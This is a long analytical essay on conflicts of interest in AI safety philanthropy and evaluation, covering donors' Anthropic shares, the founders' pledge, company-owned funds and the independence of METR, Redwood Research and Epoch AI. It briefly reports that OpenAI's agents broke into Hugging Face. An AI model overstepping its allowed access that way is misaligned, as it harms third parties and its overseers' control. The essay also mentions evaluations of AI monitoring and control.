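Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main funder, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, were both early investors in Anthropic. Recusing an evaluator does not address the conflict created by a donor's shares. The sums involved grew in November 2026, when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The listing made the company's founders and many of its staff rich enough to become major funders of AI safety.

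### The early investors

Moskovitz helped finance Anthropic near its start and was a non-voting board observer. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reproduces part of a New York Times article about him from the day of Anthropic's listing. A spokesman told the newspaper that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had transferred their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. The spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

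Outsiders don't know how large the stake is. The Times wrote only that it would be worth billions. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* describes a $500 million transfer in November 2025 that covered only part of the couple's shares. This conflicts with the spokesman's account. Longterm Wiki has no primary source for its estimates of the stake, and the spokesman was in a better position to know. The discrepancy still matters because the couple could profit from any shares they kept.

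Tax returns don't settle the question either. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* shows the assets of the couple's foundation growing from $4.0 billion in June 2022 to $7.9 billion in June 2024, but these returns end before the transfer. At the listing, 0.1 percent of Anthropic was worth about $1.5 billion, so even a few tenths of a percent would be large compared with everything Good Ventures owned in mid-2024.

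Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and every other frontier AI company should slow down.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. He has explained his investments in AI companies partly as a way to displace money from investors who care less about safety. Open Philanthropy's reasoning for its 2017 grant to OpenAI was similar, but it got no equity. Buying shares for this purpose also gives the investor a financial interest in the company's success.

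FTX, a much larger early investor, put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022. After FTX went bankrupt, the people winding it up sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion and used the money to repay creditors. The gain didn't help the Future Fund's grantees, because their funding depended on the donor staying solvent.

### How shares can influence a donor's grants

The most obvious risk is personal gain, since a donor with Anthropic shares could lose money if a campaign for stricter rules succeeds. Giving the shares irrevocably to a charity removes this interest. If Moskovitz and Tuna gave away their whole stake, they have dealt with the problem more thoroughly than any recusal rule could.

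Donating the shares to a nonprofit that funds AI safety leaves a second risk, because the nonprofit's grant budget then rises and falls with Anthropic's value. Suppose it holds $5 billion of the shares and is considering a $20 million grant to campaign for a law that would cut Anthropic's value by 10 percent. If the grant raises the chance of the law passing by one percentage point, the expected loss on the shares is $5 million, so the grant effectively costs $25 million. With a $50 billion holding, the expected loss would be $50 million, more than the grant.

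This kind of influence is hard to resist because it doesn't feel selfish. A person who cares only about AI safety could sincerely conclude that hurting Anthropic would leave less money for safety research, and may sometimes be right. But the argument always favours the company, and the people making it are unlikely to examine it as critically as they would an argument for protecting their own money.

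Loyalty can also influence a donor who has no money at stake. Moskovitz helped start Anthropic because he believed it would be good for safety, so his judgement looks better if the company turns out to be careful. He knows its leaders and has sat in on their board meetings. His statement at the listing suggests that this loyalty has limits, although he criticised all the frontier companies and did not single out anything Anthropic had done.

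What a donor does with the shares determines which of these influences remain:

| What the donor does | Personal gain | Grant budget tied to the company | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the shares | Remains | Remains, if the donor's wealth pays for the grants | Remains |
| Gives them to a nonprofit that funds AI safety | Removed | Remains until the nonprofit sells | Remains |
| Gives them to a charity with no role in AI | Removed | Removed | Remains |
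| Sells them and invests in other things | Removed | Removed, unless the new investments also depend on AI | Remains |

Coefficient Giving plans to donate the shares from its newer investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, which is an example of the third option. A malaria charity can benefit from a rising share price without making any decisions about AI policy. Moskovitz and Tuna could show that they did the same with their Anthropic shares by naming the nonprofit that received them. If that nonprofit funds AI safety work, its grantees and the public have good reason to know.

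There is a serious argument, which some donors call mission hedging, for keeping AI shares in an AI safety fund. AI companies will probably be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work will be most urgent. If progress stalls, the fund loses money, but there is less safety work to fund. However, the price of one company's shares is an imprecise measure of danger. If a less careful competitor overtook Anthropic, Anthropic could lose most of its value, and a fund that held its shares would be short of money when the risk was growing. Shares in many AI companies and their suppliers would be a better hedge, but they would still give the fund a financial interest in opposing strict regulation of the industry.

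### A foundation with half its assets in one company

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, half of it in one AI company, and spends 5 percent of its assets each year. If the company's value falls by 80 percent, the foundation's shares drop from $5 billion to $1 billion. The foundation then has $6 billion left and can spend $300 million a year instead of $500 million.

New applicants face a much steeper fall. If the foundation has already promised $250 million a year to existing grantees, the money for new grants falls from $250 million to $50 million, or by 80 percent. The foundation could avoid this by spending more of its remaining assets, but that would leave less for later years.

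If the company succeeds, the foundation becomes more dependent on it even without buying more shares. If the shares first rise fivefold to $25 billion, they make up 83 percent of a $30 billion foundation. The same 80 percent fall then removes two-thirds of the foundation's wealth.

| | Shares in the company | Other assets | Total | Yearly spending at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $5B | $5B | $10B | $500M |
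| After an 80 percent fall | $1B | $5B | $6B | $300M |
| After a fivefold rise | $25B | $5B | $30B | $1.5B |
| After a fivefold rise and an 80 percent fall | $5B | $5B | $10B | $500M |

In the last case, the foundation is as rich as when it began, but its grantees may have tripled their staff because of the higher budget. A fivefold rise is plausible. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026, though part of the increase was new money from investors.

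Foundations can soften these swings. In the year to June 2022, Good Ventures' assets fell by about 9 percent, but its charitable payments rose from $168 million to $344 million. The next year it received $1.9 billion in new contributions. A fund with a rich living donor can keep giving through a bad year, as long as the donor's other wealth does not depend on the same company.

### The founders' pledge and staff donations

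Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to donate 80 percent of their shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledge at $37.8 billion in early 2026. By October it was worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private share price, and at the November listing price, $112 billion. The pledge's value almost tripled within a year as the share price rose, and it could fall just as quickly.

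The founders could also change their minds. Anthropic calls the pledge voluntary and revocable in its own filing, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Until the founders give the shares away, they keep their personal stake in the company and the power to decide which charities benefit. An organisation that hopes for a gift may be more careful about criticising Anthropic than one that has already received its money.

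The founders could give away their ordinary shares without losing control of Anthropic. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), their special class of share carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote but no claim on profits. This weakens Karnofsky's 2024 defense of keeping some of his family's shares, which rested partly on their votes. A charity that received the founders' ordinary shares would gain little influence over Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that all the ordinary voting shares together carry the remaining 49.9 percent of the general vote. That vote elects three of the seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four.

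Anthropic's 5,300 employees may also give large amounts. The company matches their gifts of equity with non-voting shares. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the filing showed a substantial non-cash expense related to charitable giving. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so charities have to plan for donations whose value nobody knows yet.

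Unlike a large foundation, staff donors are thousands of people who make their own decisions, so some will fund work that their employer dislikes. But they share a workplace, a financial interest in the same company and often a similar view of AI risk. Transformer raises the concern that their giving could strengthen a single worldview in the organisations meant to monitor companies like Anthropic. Their donations could also reach the evaluators who review Anthropic's safety claims.

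Political donations give some early evidence of what these donors will support. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation, and its employees gave $401,250 to the campaigns of four such candidates. These donations suggest that people with AI wealth will not oppose all regulation. They are weaker evidence that the donors would support rules that seriously hurt Anthropic, since the company itself has backed some AI laws.

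### Funds that belong to the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5 percent of the company's shares to its own fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which could make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people. One possible focus is workers who lose out because of AI. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026) puts the contribution at about 847 million shares, worth roughly $70 billion at the listing price of $83.

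The board may add up to 2 percent more of the company's shares to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline. This makes the fund unusually sensitive to the share price. If the company were worth $100, the fund's 5 percent would be worth $5. If the company's value then rose by 50 percent to $150 and the board added the full 2 percent, the fund would own 7 percent, worth $10.50, which is more than double its original value. If the company's value instead fell by half, the fund would lose half its value.

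Anthropic owns the fund outright through a limited liability company, which the self-dealing rules for private foundations do not cover. Anthropic chose this structure so that it could use different forms of giving, and it promised not to spend any of the fund's Anthropic equity on lobbying or political donations. Few people would expect the fund to pay for a campaign against Anthropic, so its conflict is at least obvious. In the earlier example of a law that would cut Anthropic's value by 10 percent, a grant that made the law one percentage point more likely would cost a $70 billion fund $70 million in expected value.

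The fund may also do little for independent safety research. Anthropic said it keeps its own safety research in-house because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has listed the 5 percent contribution among the things the company did for safety at a high commercial cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the items on the list were costly but thinks other considerations compelled the company to do several of them. A large gift can be a real sacrifice and still earn the donor goodwill from nonprofits that hope to receive some of it.

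OpenAI's arrangement is different because its parent is a nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation has formal authority over the company and owns 26 percent of it, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. More than 60 organisations have joined a coalition that wants OpenAI's charitable assets to keep serving the public.

The foundation's two roles can conflict. If its safety committee delayed a new model and OpenAI's value fell by 5 percent as a result, the foundation's $130 billion stake would lose $6.5 billion, or 26 times what Manifund expected the foundation to give away in 2026. The directors might rightly accept that loss, since the foundation exists to benefit the public. But a foundation with ordinary investments would not lose so much by being cautious.

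### Berger's estimate of $40 billion a year

Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, discussed how large this new giving could be in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The discussion started from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners spent 10 percent of that each year, they would give away around $37 billion, which Berger rounded to "$40-ish billion". That is four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but less than a tenth of all US philanthropy.

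The estimate depends heavily on how fast people give and on share prices. At 5 percent a year, donors would give $18.5 billion. If the companies' shares fell by 80 percent before anyone sold, donors giving at the 10 percent rate would give $7.4 billion. Donors may also give more slowly than in the model. The historian Benjamin Soskis told AsiaOne that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes, although he expects the sense of danger around AI to make these donors give with more urgency.

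Most of the money would go to other causes, such as global health. But if one-twentieth of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, more than Manifund expected from all thirteen funders in its bulletin for 2026.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. The comparison overstates the problem for now, because most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. It could become accurate within a few years if donors connected with Anthropic and OpenAI provide most of the field's budget. Safety organisations could then lose much of their income when AI shares fall, even if AI is no less dangerous.

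The prospect of this money creates a conflict of interest for Coefficient Giving that is unrelated to Moskovitz's shares. Coefficient invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic executives. Coefficient now has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic's staff, much like a grantmaker who hopes to work there.

Berger rejected the idea that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation". He said it did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which hired one of his colleagues. Coefficient has publicly asked for more funders to enter AI safety and correct its blind spots. New donors would help only if they made their own decisions, but many may give their money to Coefficient because they have no time to study the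 field.

### What Coefficient Giving will not fund

Some critics believe that ties to Anthropic already influence which groups get money. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that she has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer also expects PauseAI and MIRI to receive little of the money from Anthropic shares.

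Others have described a subtler effect on the effective altruism movement as a whole. Even people in the movement who own no shares may criticise Anthropic too gently, attack OpenAI too eagerly or adjust their policy proposals in Anthropic's favour if they expect allies at Anthropic to donate billions to their causes.

Habryka said Open Philanthropy seemed unwilling to fund AI policy work that was even slightly right of centre. He thought this was because Moskovitz, a major donor to the Democratic Party, did not want to be associated with the political right, rather than because of conflicts of interest. He thought many staff would have liked to fund more such work but had to respect Moskovitz's limits. He also suspected that an organisation could lose its grant over public criticism of Moskovitz or Good Ventures.

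Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy supported explicitly bipartisan work. One example was the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in both Democratic and Republican congressional offices. Habryka has an interest in how Moskovitz's money is spent because he runs an organisation that needs grants. However, his explanation was less damaging to Open Philanthropy than accusing it of serving Anthropic would have been.

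A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team answered some of these criticisms in late 2024. The staff member confirmed that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre policy advocacy, but said the limits were vague and much narrower than Habryka had claimed. Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such projects to other donors, and advised more than 20 such donors on catastrophic risks. The staff member believed that good proposals were scarcer than money, and that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for this kind of work.

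Habryka did not find this reassuring. He estimated that about 95 percent of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced still came from Good Ventures, and offered to bet on it. The staff member said the figure was lower, especially for AI governance, but also said that the other donors declined most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. A project that Good Ventures would not support therefore had a worse chance of being funded, even if another donor eventually paid for it.

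The staff member said that frontier AI companies were creating enormous risks, that their safety and security precautions were inadequate, and that too few people in the field criticised them. The staff member also said that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with its basic assumptions, including some who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe at all, and that some organisations it supported advocated policies that nearly every frontier company seemed to oppose.

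The staff member then listed grantees and staff who had criticised AI companies. Readers found that the list wrongly included two journalists from a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded, and the staff member corrected it. The mistake does not refute the general point, but the list was a set of convenient examples, so it could not show how often grantees criticised Anthropic in particular.

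The competing explanations predict different patterns of grants:

| Pattern | If AI shareholdings drive the decisions | If political caution drives them | If staff simply choose the best proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grants to groups that want a pause | Expected | Possible, if the donor fears embarrassment | Possible, if staff doubt the strategy |
| Few grants for right-of-centre advocacy | No particular reason to expect it | Expected | Possible, if few good groups apply |
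| Grants to groups that back rules Anthropic opposes | Unlikely | Possible | Expected in some cases |
| Gentler treatment of Anthropic than of OpenAI | Expected | No particular reason to expect it | Expected only if Anthropic behaves better |

Elmore's case fits all three columns, so by itself it is weak evidence of bias. Coefficient turns down most applicants. Suppose an unbiased funder would reject 90 percent of groups like hers and a biased one would reject 99 percent. One rejection would then multiply the odds of bias by only 1.1. Rejections of ten separate groups would multiply them by about 2.6, which is worth taking seriously but far from proof.

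The limit on right-of-centre advocacy is better established, because the Open Philanthropy staff member partly confirmed it. Moskovitz's politics explain it more naturally than his Anthropic shares do. Still, the limit shows that the main donor's preferences can keep money from work the staff consider valuable. That makes it harder to dismiss the idea that a preference about AI companies could do the same, although nobody has confirmed that to a similar degree.

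Tallinn's giving is a counterexample to the strongest version of the critics' theory. MIRI wants an international halt to superintelligence development, which would be disastrous for Anthropic's business. SFF, whose main funder is Tallinn, still recommended a $1.6 million grant to MIRI in 2025. Evaluators directed that money, but the funders could have changed the amount.

The pattern in the table's last row would be the most informative, but outsiders can't check it properly because they would need to compare how Coefficient treats critics of Anthropic and equally capable critics of OpenAI, including the applicants it rejected. Coefficient could do this itself, or let an independent researcher do it in confidence. The share transfer offers another possible test, because if personal gain had been influencing grants, Coefficient should have become more willing to fund Anthropic's critics after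 early 2025. If it did not, the cause could still be loyalty, a grant budget tied to the shares or an honest judgement about the proposals.

One commenter in the 2024 discussion did not object to Good Ventures' political limits, since donors may decline to fund work that conflicts with their values, but thought a funder of its size should announce which areas it won't support. Other donors could then step in, and people wouldn't plan careers around grants that will never come. Such an announcement would probably work better for right-of-centre policy work, which donors with different politics can fund, than for work on an AI pause, because many of the new donors who might support a pause will owe their wealth to the companies that would have to halt development.

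## METR, Redwood Research and Epoch AI: evaluators' links to the companies they assess

Donors with AI shares also support some of the organisations that test AI models and check the companies' safety claims. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of two, Redwood Research and Epoch AI. A third, METR, refuses money from AI companies and their staff, but critics argued in September 2026 that it still depended on Anthropic. Dario Amodei had just proposed that every frontier AI company let evaluators work inside it with nearly as much access as an employee, and had named METR as an example.

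Recusal is less useful for evaluators than for grantmakers. A grantmaker with a conflict of interest can hand an application to a colleague, but an evaluator's ties to a company may involve the whole organisation, and few other groups have the skills to replace it.

### METR's donors, free tokens and staff

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. METR names a wide range of donors on its website. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. Other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK's AI Security Institute, pooled funds such as Longview's, and people from the trading firm Jane Street. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income.

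METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* also rules out gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. That rule will matter more in 2027, when most of Anthropic's staff can start to donate their shares. It doesn't cover investors such as Tallinn, who can still give.

METR accepts free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI, has written that companies gave it free access for its evaluations, and that several also gave it free access for research when it wasn't evaluating anything for them. The research access creates more of a conflict. An evaluator has to use a company's model to test it, and it would be odd for the company to charge for that. But when METR uses free tokens for its own engineering, a company it assesses is covering an ordinary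 business cost. METR could pay for that work out of donations, though the bill might be large.

Some of METR's staff came from the companies it assesses. Barnes used to work at OpenAI, as did the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in 2025, reportedly because he thought its economic research was turning into advocacy. Former employees may be biased against a company as well as for it. Ajeya Cotra, also on METR's technical staff, used to work at Open Philanthropy.

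In its published conflict of interest policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose any that remain in the assessment concerned. In one such disclosure, which the critic SE Gyges later quoted, METR states that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. This is more than most funders in the field publish about friendships, but the disclosure doesn't show whether the people who assessed Anthropic had friends there. METR could answer that without naming anyone by reporting how many members of a team had a close tie to someone whose work they reviewed.

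METR's public list of ties may also be incomplete. In a post on confidentiality, METR (2026) explained that it sorts information, including details of its funding and relationships with AI companies, into six levels of secrecy.

### The alleged chain from Anthropic's shares to METR

The boldest version of the September criticism came from Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026). He wrote that Moskovitz had put Anthropic stock, now worth more than $7 billion, into Good Ventures, and that Good Ventures was by far the largest funder of a network that includes METR. He concluded that METR could not risk hurting Anthropic and was in effect "on Anthropic's payroll". He called for a congressional investigation.

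Two days later, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) described a more detailed chain of financial links. Coefficient Giving's main donors invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded Christiano's Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project before it became independent in December 2023. According to Gyges, METR had also recently received $10 million from a programme at the think tank RAND that Coefficient had funded.

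The evidence for these links varies a great deal:

| Link | Evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna invested in Anthropic | Their spokesman described what they did with the stake | Confirmed |
| Good Ventures now holds those shares | Bass asserts it, but the spokesman declined to name the nonprofit that received them | Unconfirmed |
| Open Philanthropy funded METR's parent organisation | A grant of $1.25 million in November 2022, after an earlier one that March | Documented |
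| Coefficient's money reaches METR through RAND | Gyges reports the $10 million | Reported by a critic |
| Coefficient and RAND intended the money for METR | Gyges suspects this and admits having no proof | A guess |
| Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, funded METR | A $548,000 grant through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 | Documented |
| METR softens its findings to protect Anthropic's value | Neither critic cites a softened finding | Unsupported |

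Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* gives the details of the 2022 grant. Its *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* names Tallinn as the source of the 2025 money, of which $428,000 was a matching pledge. METR's clearest recent link to an Anthropic investor is therefore to Tallinn rather than Moskovitz. The 2025 sum is also fairly small. If Gyges is right about RAND, the RAND grant was 18 times as large.

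Anthropic doesn't pay METR, and several of METR's named donors, such as Pew and the British government's institute, would still have money if Anthropic failed, so "payroll" is the wrong word for any of these links. In Bass's argument, METR gains when Anthropic prospers, which should make its findings reassuring, and also when people fear AI, which should make them alarming. Because the argument fits both kinds of finding, it is hard to test against anything METR publishes.

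A more modest version of the argument is harder to dismiss. Even if METR's own donors are independent, its staff may hope for later grants or jobs elsewhere in AI safety, where much of the money may soon come from people who own Anthropic shares.

Gyges put more weight on personal ties than on money. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges thought METR would fail a similar test. Gyges also pointed out that METR had only about 35 employees and that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time, whereas banks can't dismiss their government supervisors. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This would cost little compared with the assessments, and the firm could check private relationships without publishing them.

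The critics had their own causes. Bass warned that Anthropic's messages about danger could slow American AI and let China win. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked METR's links to RAND and its chief executive's views on open borders. The foundation campaigns against what it regards as online censorship, and it fears that evaluators will gain influence over what AI systems may tell people. Gyges wanted government regulation and thought embedded evaluators would be used as a substitute for it. These motives do not disprove the documented links, but they are a reason to consider the links separately from the critics' conclusions.

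### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had criticised Anthropic before the dispute. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

The next disagreement concerned Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic told the public the research was significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR could read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this was more likely too high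 than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

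METR published its own estimate on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

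These reviews are evidence against the claim that METR can't contradict Anthropic, but the November ones are weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic listed on the stock market that month. The finding that its models were improving faster than it had admitted embarrassed the company over its candour, but it may also have pleased investors. The May review is better evidence of independence because it criticised the quality of Anthropic's reasoning, which is hard to present as good news.

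### Who can remove evidence

Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic removed much of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible safety reason, but a company would also want this for commercial reasons, and Anthropic decided which details qualified.

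METR could share its main conclusions freely. It could also disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These terms were a large improvement on those of its early pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic, which were under nondisclosure agreements. METR had no right to publish its findings from those pilots, and it asked people not to describe them as audits.

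Anthropic has since promised better terms. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) explains that, under the new agreement, Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in categories set beforehand.

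On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms Apollo announced for its work at OpenAI.

| Assessment | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Any non-public information | That there were redactions, and whether the findings depended on them |
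| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Set categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Whether METR thinks a redaction was justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

The new Anthropic terms will help less if the company interprets its redaction categories broadly. "Model architecture", for example, could cover much of the evidence about how quickly its models are improving. METR's right to call a redaction unjustified is therefore the more useful protection, because Anthropic would then have to explain itself in public.

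Under an extra restriction in its agreement, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against rumours and misunderstandings, but gives OpenAI some control over what its staff reveal. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

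Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI had fallen short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. For example, METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single training run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. Mowshowitz has a minor connection to METR, since he was a recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, which supported METR.

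### Redwood Research's work for OpenAI

Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to misbehave. In 2026, OpenAI chose Redwood as one of two outside groups to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers.

Redwood's money comes largely from outside the companies it assesses. Stan reports that it is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research — General Support (2023)* (2026) records an earlier grant of $5.3 million. Redwood could therefore risk displeasing OpenAI, an advantage over a consultancy that needs the next contract.

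OpenAI still decided whom to invite. A company under investigation has a reason to choose reviewers it expects to be fair or lenient, and reviewers who hope to be invited again have a reason not to be too harsh. Redwood's funding from Coefficient could bias it against OpenAI, because Coefficient's main donors invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. Redwood has also worked with Anthropic, which gave a Redwood researcher unusually deep access to Claude for a joint study in 2024.

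These two pressures don't cancel out, because a sceptic could blame OpenAI's choice of reviewer if Redwood's conclusions were mild, and OpenAI's supporters could blame Coefficient if they were severe. Hugging Face or a government body could have selected the reviewers instead, which would have removed OpenAI's influence over the choice without requiring Redwood to give up its grant.

OpenAI released its own report on the breach in August. In October an outside organisation published the results of a separate exercise, which METR's *Updates* lists as a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, carried out by one METR employee and one Redwood employee. It is better for the evaluator to publish the results than for the company to do so, because the evaluator writes the summary and decides which findings to emphasise, even if the company can redact some details.

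Using two organisations also provides a modest check, since each can notice if the other is too generous. But METR and Redwood have close ties. Ryan Greenblatt was a senior researcher at Redwood for years and is now on METR's technical staff. A reviewer with no ties to either would add more independence, provided they understood the work.

### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath disclosure

Unlike METR, Epoch AI takes payment from AI companies. It is a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress and creates benchmarks (sets of problems for comparing models). Epoch AI lists paid or joint projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including evaluations of models for Google DeepMind and xAI. It publishes the names and subjects of these projects but not the amounts, so readers can't tell how much of its income comes from companies whose models it tests.

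Coefficient Giving has donated about $47.8 million to Epoch AI since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Its total makes up about 96 percent of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have also contributed.

Epoch's best-known conflict concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch paid mathematicians to write. When Epoch presented the benchmark in November 2024, it did not mention OpenAI's funding. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent of the problems; earlier models had solved no more than 2 percent. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper the same day.

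Many of the mathematicians learned of OpenAI's role only then or in January 2025, when a LessWrong post drew attention to it. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told only some contributors that an AI company was paying, and had not named the company. Besiroglu acknowledged that this was a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

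Because OpenAI's role was kept secret, contributors had no chance to refuse to write problems for it. A mathematician who worried about AI might have written problems for an independent nonprofit but not for OpenAI. People who read the o3 result didn't know that OpenAI, which announced it, had paid for the test and could see most of the questions and answers.

OpenAI owned the problems it had commissioned. Epoch kept back a small set, later fixed at about 50 problems, whose solutions OpenAI would not see. OpenAI also agreed verbally not to train its models on the material, and there is no evidence that it broke this agreement. But a company can gain an advantage without training on a test, for example by using the questions to decide which version of a model to develop further. The released version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, lower than the result OpenAI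 had announced. The difference doesn't prove cheating, because OpenAI's result was for an earlier version with more computing power.

After the dispute, Epoch promised to tell contributors from the start who was paying, who would see the data and how they would use it. It now publicly commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. When it chooses partners, it also considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. These promises address the main failure of 2024, as long as Epoch refuses contracts that would prevent it from keeping them.

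Some money for FrontierMath now comes from philanthropy. Coefficient gave $70,000 for improvements in March 2025, and Schmidt Sciences supported a pilot for a new version made of unsolved problems. But Epoch has continued to work with OpenAI, on two FrontierMath projects in 2026, one of them an audit of the data. That year Epoch also used the benchmark, which OpenAI had helped to create, to evaluate a mathematics system for Google DeepMind, an OpenAI competitor.

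Epoch also has its own financial interest, because it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares as a mission hedge. It describes the portfolio as diversified but doesn't name the companies. It could keep most of the hedge and avoid the most direct conflict by holding shares in chipmakers and excluding any company whose models it evaluates.

### Money, access and future jobs

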